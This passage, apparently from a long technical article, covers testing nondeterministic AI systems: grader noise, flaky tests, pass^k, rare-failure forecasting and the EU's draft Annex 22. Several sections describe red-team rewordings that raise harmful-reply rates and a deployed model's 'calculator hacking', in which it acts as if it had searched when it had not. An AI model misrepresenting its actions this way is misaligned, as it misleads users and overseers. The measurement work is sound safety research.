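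Most real systems have a mixture of these problems, and the proportions depend on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and variation between identical requests accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. The 36% overstates sensitivity to wording alone, because only four of the ten prompts were minor changes to the basic prompt, and some of the others added an example or a creative persona.

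### Noise in human judgement

Psychologists have a similar way of dividing up the variation in people's decisions. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein propose a "noise audit", in which many people judge the same cases independently and the auditor measures how far they disagree. The audit distinguishes three kinds of noise:

- Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one judge's sentences are two years longer than another's across all cases.
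- Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when one is unusually hard on burglars and another on fraudsters.
- Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions on the same case, caused by passing influences such as tiredness.

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to radiotherapy, divides error into bias and variance, as *The Hot Mess of AI* does, but calls the variance system noise squared and splits it further:

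$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that varies from moment to moment, and the rest is stable. The same distinction separates A from B. A judge who is always hard on burglars is like A, and one whose sentences depend on the time of day is like B or C.

The comparison fails in several ways. Level noise requires more than one judge. If an insurer replaces a hundred claims handlers with one chatbot, the level noise disappears, but if the chatbot is too strict, it is too strict with everyone, which counts as bias. Sensitivity to wording also has no clear place in the comparison. An auditor who treats ten phrasings as one case would record A's changing answers as occasion noise, even though A always gives the same answer to the same phrasing.

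Occasion noise also combines B and C, because nobody can save a judge's mood and replay it, but a tester can often save and replay the state of a pipeline. People also remember their earlier answers, so repeating a question too soon can understate the noise. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), occasion noise makes up at least 20% of a person's own error when they guess twice in quick succession, and at least 49% when three weeks pass between the guesses. A model without a memory doesn't have this problem, so a tester can repeat a question immediately.

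In Ng, Reese and Zeneli's *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, two models predicted the outcomes of legal cases. Their predictions varied little or not at all between repeats, but their accuracy was close to chance. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* explains that Kahneman and his co-authors hold that noise implies error, but that judgments without noise can still be wrong.

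NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* reports that language models are often as accurate as people and show less of this natural variability, but are more sensitive to small changes in the situation. That resembles A, though a small change in the facts can be a good reason for a different decision.

The most detailed evidence comes from Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, who had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam three times each. Sunkavalli does not use Kahneman's terms, but the sources of variance correspond closely to them:

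| Source of variance in the marks | Closest kind of noise | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Some models are stricter than others on average | Level | 17% |
| Models differ in which essays and topics they favour | Stable pattern | 15% |
| A model gives the same essay different marks on repetition | Occasion | 8% |
| The essays and topics really differ | None | 60% |

A tester who only repeated the marking with one model would find just 8% of the noise. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Their marks correlated about equally well with the human ones (0.47 to 0.56), so correlation did not show this difference in strictness. On a separate set of English essays, the models' average marks were 8 to 15 times as spread out as those of two trained people.

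The occasion noise depended heavily on the temperature of 0.7 that Sunkavalli chose. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model, but left average strictness almost unchanged. Changing the model version had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a school that upgraded between two exams would have seen marks fall even if its students wrote just as well. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably.

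### When the grader varies

Żatuchin (2026) points out in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* that automated scores can vary because the answers differ, because the scoring does, or both. Suppose an agent completes every task correctly on all five runs, but the grader wrongly fails 10% of the results at random. All five runs of a task have a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of passing, so the agent appears to have mixed results on about 41% of tasks. Its expected outcome consistency on the Princeton scale is 0.71, although its real consistency is 1.

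Measured variation in graders is often this large or larger. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same pairs of responses 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The rate was only 4% to 6% for the median question, but above 20% for 28% of questions. The study deliberately used pairs of similar quality, which are hard to separate. It also shuffled the order of the two responses, so some of the changes may reflect sensitivity to order instead of variation on an identical request.

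Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models each grade the same material three times. When comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Turning off sampling made the graders consistent but no more accurate. On a test of whether summaries were faithful to their sources, the graders with sampling off agreed with human labels slightly less often than a single run with sampling on, and 1.4 to 3 points less often than the majority verdict of three such runs.

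Newer models still vary. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two of them grade 52 AI-written scientific papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%. However, Claude was more consistent on the individual items of the marking scheme, with 95% against GPT-6 Astra's 90% on the main checklist. A paper must pass every relevant item to pass a level, so one changed rating can alter its grade. Claude's changes seem to have fallen more often on items that decided the grade. GPT-6 Astra was also perfectly consistent at the higher levels, partly because it never passed a paper at those levels.

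Grades are steadier when averaged over many answers, as are the results of the systems under test. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini graded 200 answers per task ten times. The averages were precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the uncertainty in each was about as large as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

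### Separating the grader from the system

The simplest check is to save one output and have the grader mark it twenty times. The system plays no part in this, so any variation belongs to the grader. To measure both at once, the tester saves the outputs of several runs of the same request and has the grader mark each one $G$ times. If $\sigma_g^2$ is the average variance among marks for the same output, and $V$ is the variance of the outputs' average marks, the system's own variance is approximately

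$$\sigma_s^2 = V - \frac{\sigma_g^2}{G}$$

Suppose the grader marks each output five times, with $\sigma_g^2 = 0.5$ and $V = 0.4$. The grader contributes $0.5/5 = 0.1$ to the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.3 for the system. With only one mark per output, the total variance would be about 0.8, and a tester might attribute all of it to the system, although 63% would come from the grader.

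The formula works less well if the grader is much noisier on some outputs than on others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that on a safety benchmark, the variance between repeated gradings ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. Messing also warns that the grader's variance may compound with the system's, which a simple subtraction does not capture. Doing the calculation separately for each kind of output is therefore safer.

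Repeated marking also does not detect a grader that is deterministic but erratic. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that a Llama grader with sampling off changed about 12% of its verdicts when informal fillers were added to the text. Similar changes altered only about 2% of a GPT grader's verdicts. If the Llama grader marked the chatbot that rewords its refund decisions, it might pass one wording and fail another, and would repeat both marks if asked again. The formula would then attribute all the variation to the chatbot. The tester can avoid this by extracting the decision from each reply and comparing the decisions directly.

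The grader's instructions are another source of variation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a grader that always gives the same score under any one version of its instructions but different scores under different versions. Repeating one version would measure no variance. Kishore uses invented data for three models and four versions of the instructions to show how to choose between repeating marks and varying the model and instructions. Repeated marks from one model with one version agreed very well (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but reliability was only 0.74 once the choice of model and version also counted as sources of error. Marking everything five times raised this to 0.78, while four marks from two models and two versions raised it to 0.88.

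Real data can show the same pattern. On the safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreement between graders over particular items for another 16.7%. Variation between repeats accounted for less than 0.5%, because it largely averages out over many items.

A panel of different graders does not remove errors that they share. If one of $k$ graders favours answers from its own model family, averaging reduces the effect to $1/k$ of its size, according to *Decision System Engineering*, but it does not reduce a preference they all share. Kishore built a shared preference for longer answers into the invented data. The panel's marks agreed with the human markers' at least as well as the human markers' agreed with one another, and the preference showed only when Kishore compared the gap between the panel's and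 the humans' marks with the length of each answer.

Human marks are also imperfect. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found considerable noise in the human labels of two benchmarks, enough to change ChatGPT's estimated performance, often by a statistically significant amount. A tester who checks a grader against human marks should therefore have more than one person mark each answer.

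## What can a given number of test runs show?

An ordinary software test gives a program one input, runs it once and compares the output with the one the developer expects. This test would mislead the developer in a different way for each of the three insurance chatbots from the last section, which are all right 70% of the time. Chatbot A is deterministic but erratic, so if the developer tests it with a phrasing that works, it will pass every time and the developer won't notice the three phrasings that fail. Chatbot B, which picks its words at random, will pass about seven times in ten even if the code doesn't change. Chatbot C fails when other parts of its pipeline change. Developers often replace databases and other outside services with fixed stand-ins during testing, so C may pass every test and still fail with customers.

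### Tests that pass and fail by chance

Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs of the same code and fails on others. According to *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), Google reported that around 16% of its tests were flaky. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) recounts that flaky tests were involved in 84% of the changes from pass to fail at Google. A new failure there was therefore weak evidence that somebody had broken the code.

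Developers often rerun a failed test. That is reasonable if the test itself is at fault, for example because its time limit is too short. But with an AI agent, as *AgentAssay* (2026) argues, the variation comes from the system being tested, so customers will experience it too. If a team gives chatbot B three attempts and requires only one pass, B will pass the test 97% of the time, even though it misinforms 30% of customers.

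Setting a pass mark over many runs is better. Suppose the chatbot must be right in at least 18 of 20 runs. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time will pass 92% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will pass 21% of the time. *AgentAssay* reduces the number of runs needed with sequential testing, which stops as soon as the results are clear enough. Neither method helps with chatbot A, which would give the same answer in all 20 runs.

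### Tests without a right answer

In testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Many AI systems lack a good one, which is known as the oracle problem. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent may give several equally acceptable replies to one query, and that what is acceptable can depend on who is asking. Even where there is a single right answer, someone may have to work it out by hand for thousands of cases.

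Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how outputs relate to each other. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 old claims and nobody knows the correct payouts. The tester submits each claim twice, first with an excess (the part of the loss that the customer pays) of $200 and then with one of $500. If the payout goes up, at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

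*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example: replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program labels a text as positive or negative. Testers can apply one such rule to any number of cases. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni used 36 rules to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

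Passing a metamorphic test is weak evidence of correctness, since a chatbot that rejected every claim would satisfy the rule about the excess. These tests are better at finding erratic behaviour. If the system is also nondeterministic, however, a broken rule may be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot approves a claim on 90% of runs, whatever the customer's name. Two runs with different names will still disagree 18% of the time. The tester therefore has to measure how often two runs of the same request disagree, then check whether the rate is higher when the name changes.

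### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure. A single failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

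It matters a great deal which 300 runs the tester chooses.

| System | 300 runs of one prompt | One run of each of 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The system passes this prompt; the 300 runs count as one | It fails on fewer than about 1% of prompts |
| Stochastic | It fails on fewer than about 1% of runs of this prompt | Its average failure rate over all prompts is below about 1% |

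For a deterministic system, $n$ is 1 however often the tester repeats the prompt. Even if the tester picked that prompt at random, the exact formula then gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of prompts that fail, which is almost no information. The right-hand column is more useful, but it requires prompts drawn at random from the requests the system will receive in use, not from a list the developer wrote. Even when the average failure rate is low, a few prompts may fail every time.

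Two prompts with the same meaning can have very different failure rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The open model Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Three hundred runs of the original would almost certainly produce no failures, giving an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. That bound would be correct for the original wording but far too low for the worst rewording.

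Running each prompt only once can miss harmful replies that users could get by trying again. With sampling off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 requests. With sampling on and 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. The 74% may be too high, because an automated judge marked the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. Still, the test with sampling off examined a different configuration from the one users would get with sampling on.

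### Success at least once and success every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Pass@10 is useful to a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the customer-service benchmark, proposed pass^k for work in which every attempt matters. For example, an airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund ten times a day would use pass^10, because it needs all ten to be handled correctly.

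Suppose two systems are each 60% accurate. The fixed system passes the same 60% of tasks on every run and fails the rest. The random system has a 60% chance of passing each task on each run.

| System | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Random | 60% | 99% | 8% |

For the random system, pass^5 is $0.6^5$ and pass@5 is $1 - 0.4^5$. Real systems fall between the fixed and random cases. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that when τ-bench first appeared, GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks on a single run but only 25% on all of eight runs. The eight-run figure would have been 61% for a fixed system and 2% for a random one.

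To estimate these measures, the tester runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes $c$. The share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes is an unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task, and pass@k has a similar formula:

$$\widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

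If a system succeeds in four of five runs on a task, for example, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The tester then averages the estimates over the tasks. Raising the overall accuracy to the power $k$ instead would give 8% for both systems in the table. Unlike outcome consistency, pass^k gives no credit for failing a task every time.

### More tasks or more repeats?

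A tester who can afford 500 runs could try 500 tasks once each, or 100 tasks five times each. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out the trade-off. If there are $N$ tasks with $R$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{R}\right)$$

Here $V_b$ is the variance in success rates between tasks, and $V_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

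In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that $V_b = 1/12$ and $V_w = 1/6$. With these values, 500 runs give the following standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 50 | 9.3 points |

Repeats help even less when most tasks either always pass or always fail. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models, most of them at a fairly low temperature, five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the error bars by only 14%.

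Repeats are worth more if new tasks are expensive to write and check. If a new task costs $c_t$ and a run costs $c_r$, the best number of runs per task is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_w}{V_b} \times \frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

In Zhou and colleagues' data, $V_w/V_b$ was about 0.28, so five runs per task would be best if a new task cost as much as 88 runs. They recommend starting with two or three runs per task in any case, because $V_w$ can't be estimated from a single run of each task.

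On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Messing's plan is therefore to run new questions until none are left, then new wordings of the prompt. When the list of tasks is fixed, it can also help to repeat some tasks more than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more runs to tasks with success rates near 50%, where results vary most. By the standard formula for dividing a sample, a task with a 50% success rate should get about 2.3 times as many runs as one with 95%. The tester must then average the runs within each task before averaging over tasks, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) does, so that tasks with more runs don't count for more.

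### Error bars for repeated runs

The same averaging gives correct error bars. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, the tester works out the success rate for each task and calculates the standard error from those 100 numbers:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

For the fixed system, the four extra runs of each task add no information, so the standard error at 60% accuracy is 4.9 points. A common mistake is to treat all 500 runs as independent, which gives 2.2 points. That figure is about right for the random system.

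Zhou and colleagues found that the mistaken method typically produced error bars about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for predicting another attempt at the same problems. The fixed system would score exactly 60% again, so its error bar for another attempt would be zero. With correct error bars for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the model ranking were too close to tell apart.

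Tasks can also come in groups, such as when a reading test has many questions about one passage. On one such test, Miller found that allowing for the groups made the standard error three times as large. When comparing two models, he recommends giving both the same tasks and analysing the difference in their scores on each task. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

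Miller warns against lowering the temperature to shrink the error bars, because this may only turn random failures into fixed ones, as with chatbot B. In his example of true-or-false questions, turning sampling off raises $V_b$ from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce $V_b$.

### One afternoon is not a year

All these calculations assume that the test runs come from the same distribution as runs in deployment. If a tester sends the insurer's chatbot 300 random questions on a Tuesday afternoon and finds no failures, the upper bound of 1% applies only to the conditions of that afternoon. If an overloaded database spoils the answers one day in fifty, a test on a single day has a 98% chance of missing the problem.

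The runs are grouped by day, just as repeated runs are grouped by task. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 300 clean days, picked at random, to conclude that fewer than 1% of days are bad. Even then, the tester would know little about next year, when the provider may have replaced the model and the insurer may have rewritten its policies. No formula for error bars covers this kind of nondeterminism, because its odds are unknown.

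A model's performance can change with the time of day even if its name and settings stay the same. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), Tschisgale and Wulff gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores and together moved the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that providers use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, but they could not observe the servers. The study covers only one problem and one older model.

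Newer models' scores also change from day to day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day in the second half of August 2026. The top three, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. Ordinary variation between runs could reorder models with similar scores, so the swaps are weak evidence that the models themselves changed, but they do show that a ranking from a single day is unreliable.

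*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's tests before a release predicted misbehaviour afterwards. In the tests, a new model wrote the next reply in real conversations with an earlier one, and an automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

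Most of the large errors arose because the test software differed from the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was only slightly better than assuming no change from the previous model, beating that assumption on only 11 of 20 categories. The simulation did better on misbehaviour whose rate actually changed.

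### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from much smaller samples.

A prompt that produces no harmful replies in a test may still have a small chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every test prompt, often from the model's token probabilities, and study how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. They define $Q(n)$ as the chance of a harmful reply that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and assume that $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ increases linearly with $\ln n$. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger $n$.

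Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a chance of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a chance of at least 1 in 10,000. The line then predicts that the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1 in 500, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A system that looked safe in a test of 1,000 prompts could fail soon after release.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They are accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but not to certify that a system is safe. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and attackers have every reason to use prompts that don't.

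Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to measure small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They altered a model's internal state to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. If a harmful reply was 100 times as likely from the altered model, it counted as one hundredth of a reply. Their technique requires access to the model's weights.

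Testers can apply the same correction to inputs, by sampling failure-prone inputs more often and then adjusting the estimate to account for this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain sampling takes some 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. Kim, Gu and colleagues generated many versions of simple mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Sampling such values more often reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, but this works only if the early runs find the clusters.

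When sampling is off, the only source of chance is the choice of input. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often language models in this setting produce extremely long replies. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest replies, tries similar prompts and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the top tenth, the final group represents one prompt in 10,000. But the artificial prompts do not resemble real traffic, and the researchers say the results can be used to compare models under fixed conditions, not to estimate failure rates in deployment.

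### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. A test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support that figure by the rule of three. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why it applies to deterministic programs. Such a program always fails on a given sequence of inputs or never does, but nobody knows which sequences will occur in use. Its failure rate is the share of sequences in use that trigger a fault, and a tester who samples those sequences must estimate that rate with the same statistics as for a random system. The only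 exceptions are programs with few enough possible inputs to test them all and programs that someone can prove correct.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what a long run without failures should lead people to expect. If they begin with no strong opinion about the failure rate, then after $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $s$ hours is roughly

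$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has about a 50% chance of working for the next 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of working for the next million. Strong evidence from other sources could improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it can close such a large gap. Any change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier runs, which is a serious problem for a company whose AI provider replaces its models every few months.

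Butler and Finelli argue that using redundant programs does not reduce the testing needed to show a very low failure rate. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion cases. But separately written programs can share mistakes, and showing that their failures are independent at this level would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. Failures in repeated runs of one language model are even less likely to be independent. When Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from many runs, the random errors mostly disappeared, and the remaining failures were even more concentrated on particular inputs.

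## Should a system have to be deterministic before it is trusted?

In July 2025, European regulators proposed requiring AI models to be deterministic if they are used for "critical" tasks in medicines manufacturing, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be a model that examines photographs of filled vials and rejects the cracked ones. The proposal, *Annex 22*, is a draft addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, worked on it with the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

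For these uses, the draft allows only models that have stopped learning and that, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". On that basis, it says that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. Manufacturers may use them for other work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft does not explain why outputs must be identical. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, offers a likely reason. When a manufacturer validates a system, it claims that past tests are evidence of how the system will work in the future. This claim is easiest to defend if the system will repeat every test result exactly. But Drapeau also points out that drug makers already validate processes that vary. For example, a potency test that uses living cells gives a slightly different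 reading each time, so the manufacturer measures the spread, sets limits and monitors the results.

### What counts as an identical input?

The draft doesn't define "input" or "output", and the rule's effect depends on both. If the input is only the photograph of the vial, the rule could exclude some ordinary image classifiers. Under the draft, systems should log a confidence score with each classification where applicable. When a graphics processor handles more photographs at once, it may add numbers in a different order and change a score from 0.98132 to 0.98131. The vial passes either way, but if the score counts as part of the output, the outputs are not identical.

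A requirement that systems be deterministic excludes very little if the input includes everything that affects the calculation. A language model that samples its words at random is deterministic once its random seed and the other requests in the batch count as inputs. A manufacturer and an inspector who count different things as inputs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

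Even on the narrow reading, a language model could meet the condition. A manufacturer could run an open model on its own fixed hardware, with sampling off and a batch-invariant server, and get the same output for the same prompt every time. The draft would still exclude this model by name, although it presents that exclusion as a consequence of the rule about identical outputs, which the model would satisfy.

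The same model could also be erratic. Suppose it sorts reports of production faults by risk, and rates a fault "high" if the operator writes "seal failed" but "low" for "the seal had failed". It would pass any test that repeats identical reports. Some of the draft's other clauses offer more protection. They call for manufacturers to describe the common and rare variations in the input, test on enough representative data for adequate statistical confidence, and consider marking low-confidence cases as "undecided". None specifically calls for making a harmless change to a test case and checking that the answer stays the same.

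Drapeau gives four other reasons why language models fit badly with the draft, and they are better grounds for caution than varying outputs:

- A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data that it has never seen.
- A model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it actually reached that answer.
- A high token probability does not mean that a statement is true.
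- A provider can change a hosted model without the customer noticing.

Batch-invariant inference solves none of these problems. Running a private copy of the model solves only the last.

### The consultation and the delayed final text

The consultation closed in October 2025. In its response, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked regulators to allow probabilistic, generative and continuously learning models in critical uses if manufacturers could justify them through risk management. It objected to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree, and noted that the draft did not define "direct impact". It also suggested judging these models by suitable measures, including the Brier score.

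The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting that February, industry associations again asked for more flexibility, including for language models in critical uses, and the regulators took no position. By May the regulators were openly considering a change. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA working group of inspectors, said the drafters had to decide whether the text should focus on how a model affects patients and products, and how manufacturers can reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic.

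EMA held a workshop on this question, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafters on 1 July. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions it put to experts, including how well guardrails (checks that block or flag bad outputs) can contain errors and whether guardrails still work after a model update. EMA also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. If so, the rule could exclude AI from those decisions, regardless of the kind of model.

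The evidence at the open session came largely from one side, industry and professional associations. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three of these associations as leading all six topics. One of the three, ISPE, had already asked for the rule to be relaxed.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

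### What determinism is good for

Determinism makes faults much easier to find and repair. An engineer who has the request that caused a failure can reproduce it on the first try, change the code and check whether the failure is gone. If the failure appears at random in 1% of runs, she needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After the repair, she needs another 300 runs without a failure to be similarly confident that it worked.

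Determinism also makes versions easier to compare. Suppose a manufacturer keeps 500 old cases for testing updates, and two runs of the same version disagree on 50 of them. If an update changes the answers to five cases, the manufacturer will struggle to find those five among the random differences. With a deterministic system, it can run each version once, and every difference comes from the update. An update to an erratic system may change many answers, but the manufacturer will at least know which cases to examine.

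Determinism also helps auditors. A complete log shows what a system did, but an auditor may want to know what it would have done if one fact had been different. With a deterministic lending model, the auditor can change an applicant's sex, run the model again and attribute any difference in the result to that change. If the model is stochastic, the auditor has to run both versions of the application many times and compare approval rates.

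Fairness is a weaker reason to require determinism than it seems. Treating like cases alike is a basic principle of justice, and a deterministic system treats identical inputs identically, but people in the same situation rarely submit identical inputs. Chatbot A, the deterministic but erratic insurance chatbot from the earlier example, would always tell one customer that her flooded basement was covered and always tell her neighbour, who had the same policy and the same flood, that his was not, because he phrased the question differently.

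An operator can get most of these benefits with sampling left on. If it records the random seed and runs a batch-invariant server, it can reproduce any reply later, even though the words were sampled at random.

### When the same error happens every time

A wrong answer can look more authoritative if the system always repeats it. No Failsafe's *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* argues that users are more likely to notice a mistake when it varies from run to run, while a mistake that never changes comes to seem normal. The article offers no data, and only people who ask more than once would see the variation. Schuff and colleagues' small study also found that random noise did not make a program feel less predictable to its users. Operators can make better use of the variation than users can, by running each request three times and sending any disagreement to a person. This check would add nothing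 on a deterministic system, because all three runs would give the same answer.

The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a real case in Pharmaceutical Online. A drug company used an AI tool to rate production faults by risk, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it did not find the words it had learned, such as "sterile", and rated every fault low or medium, though some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and the company discovered the problem only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

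This case supports both sides. The reviewers missed a consistent error because they saw one rating at a time. But its consistency also made the error visible in the totals. If the tool had underrated the same number of faults at random across all sites, no site would have stood out.

No Failsafe makes a similar point about security. A prompt that gets past a model's safety training every time is more useful to an attacker than one that works only occasionally. But the advantage is small if the attacker can keep trying. A prompt that works on one run in 50 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

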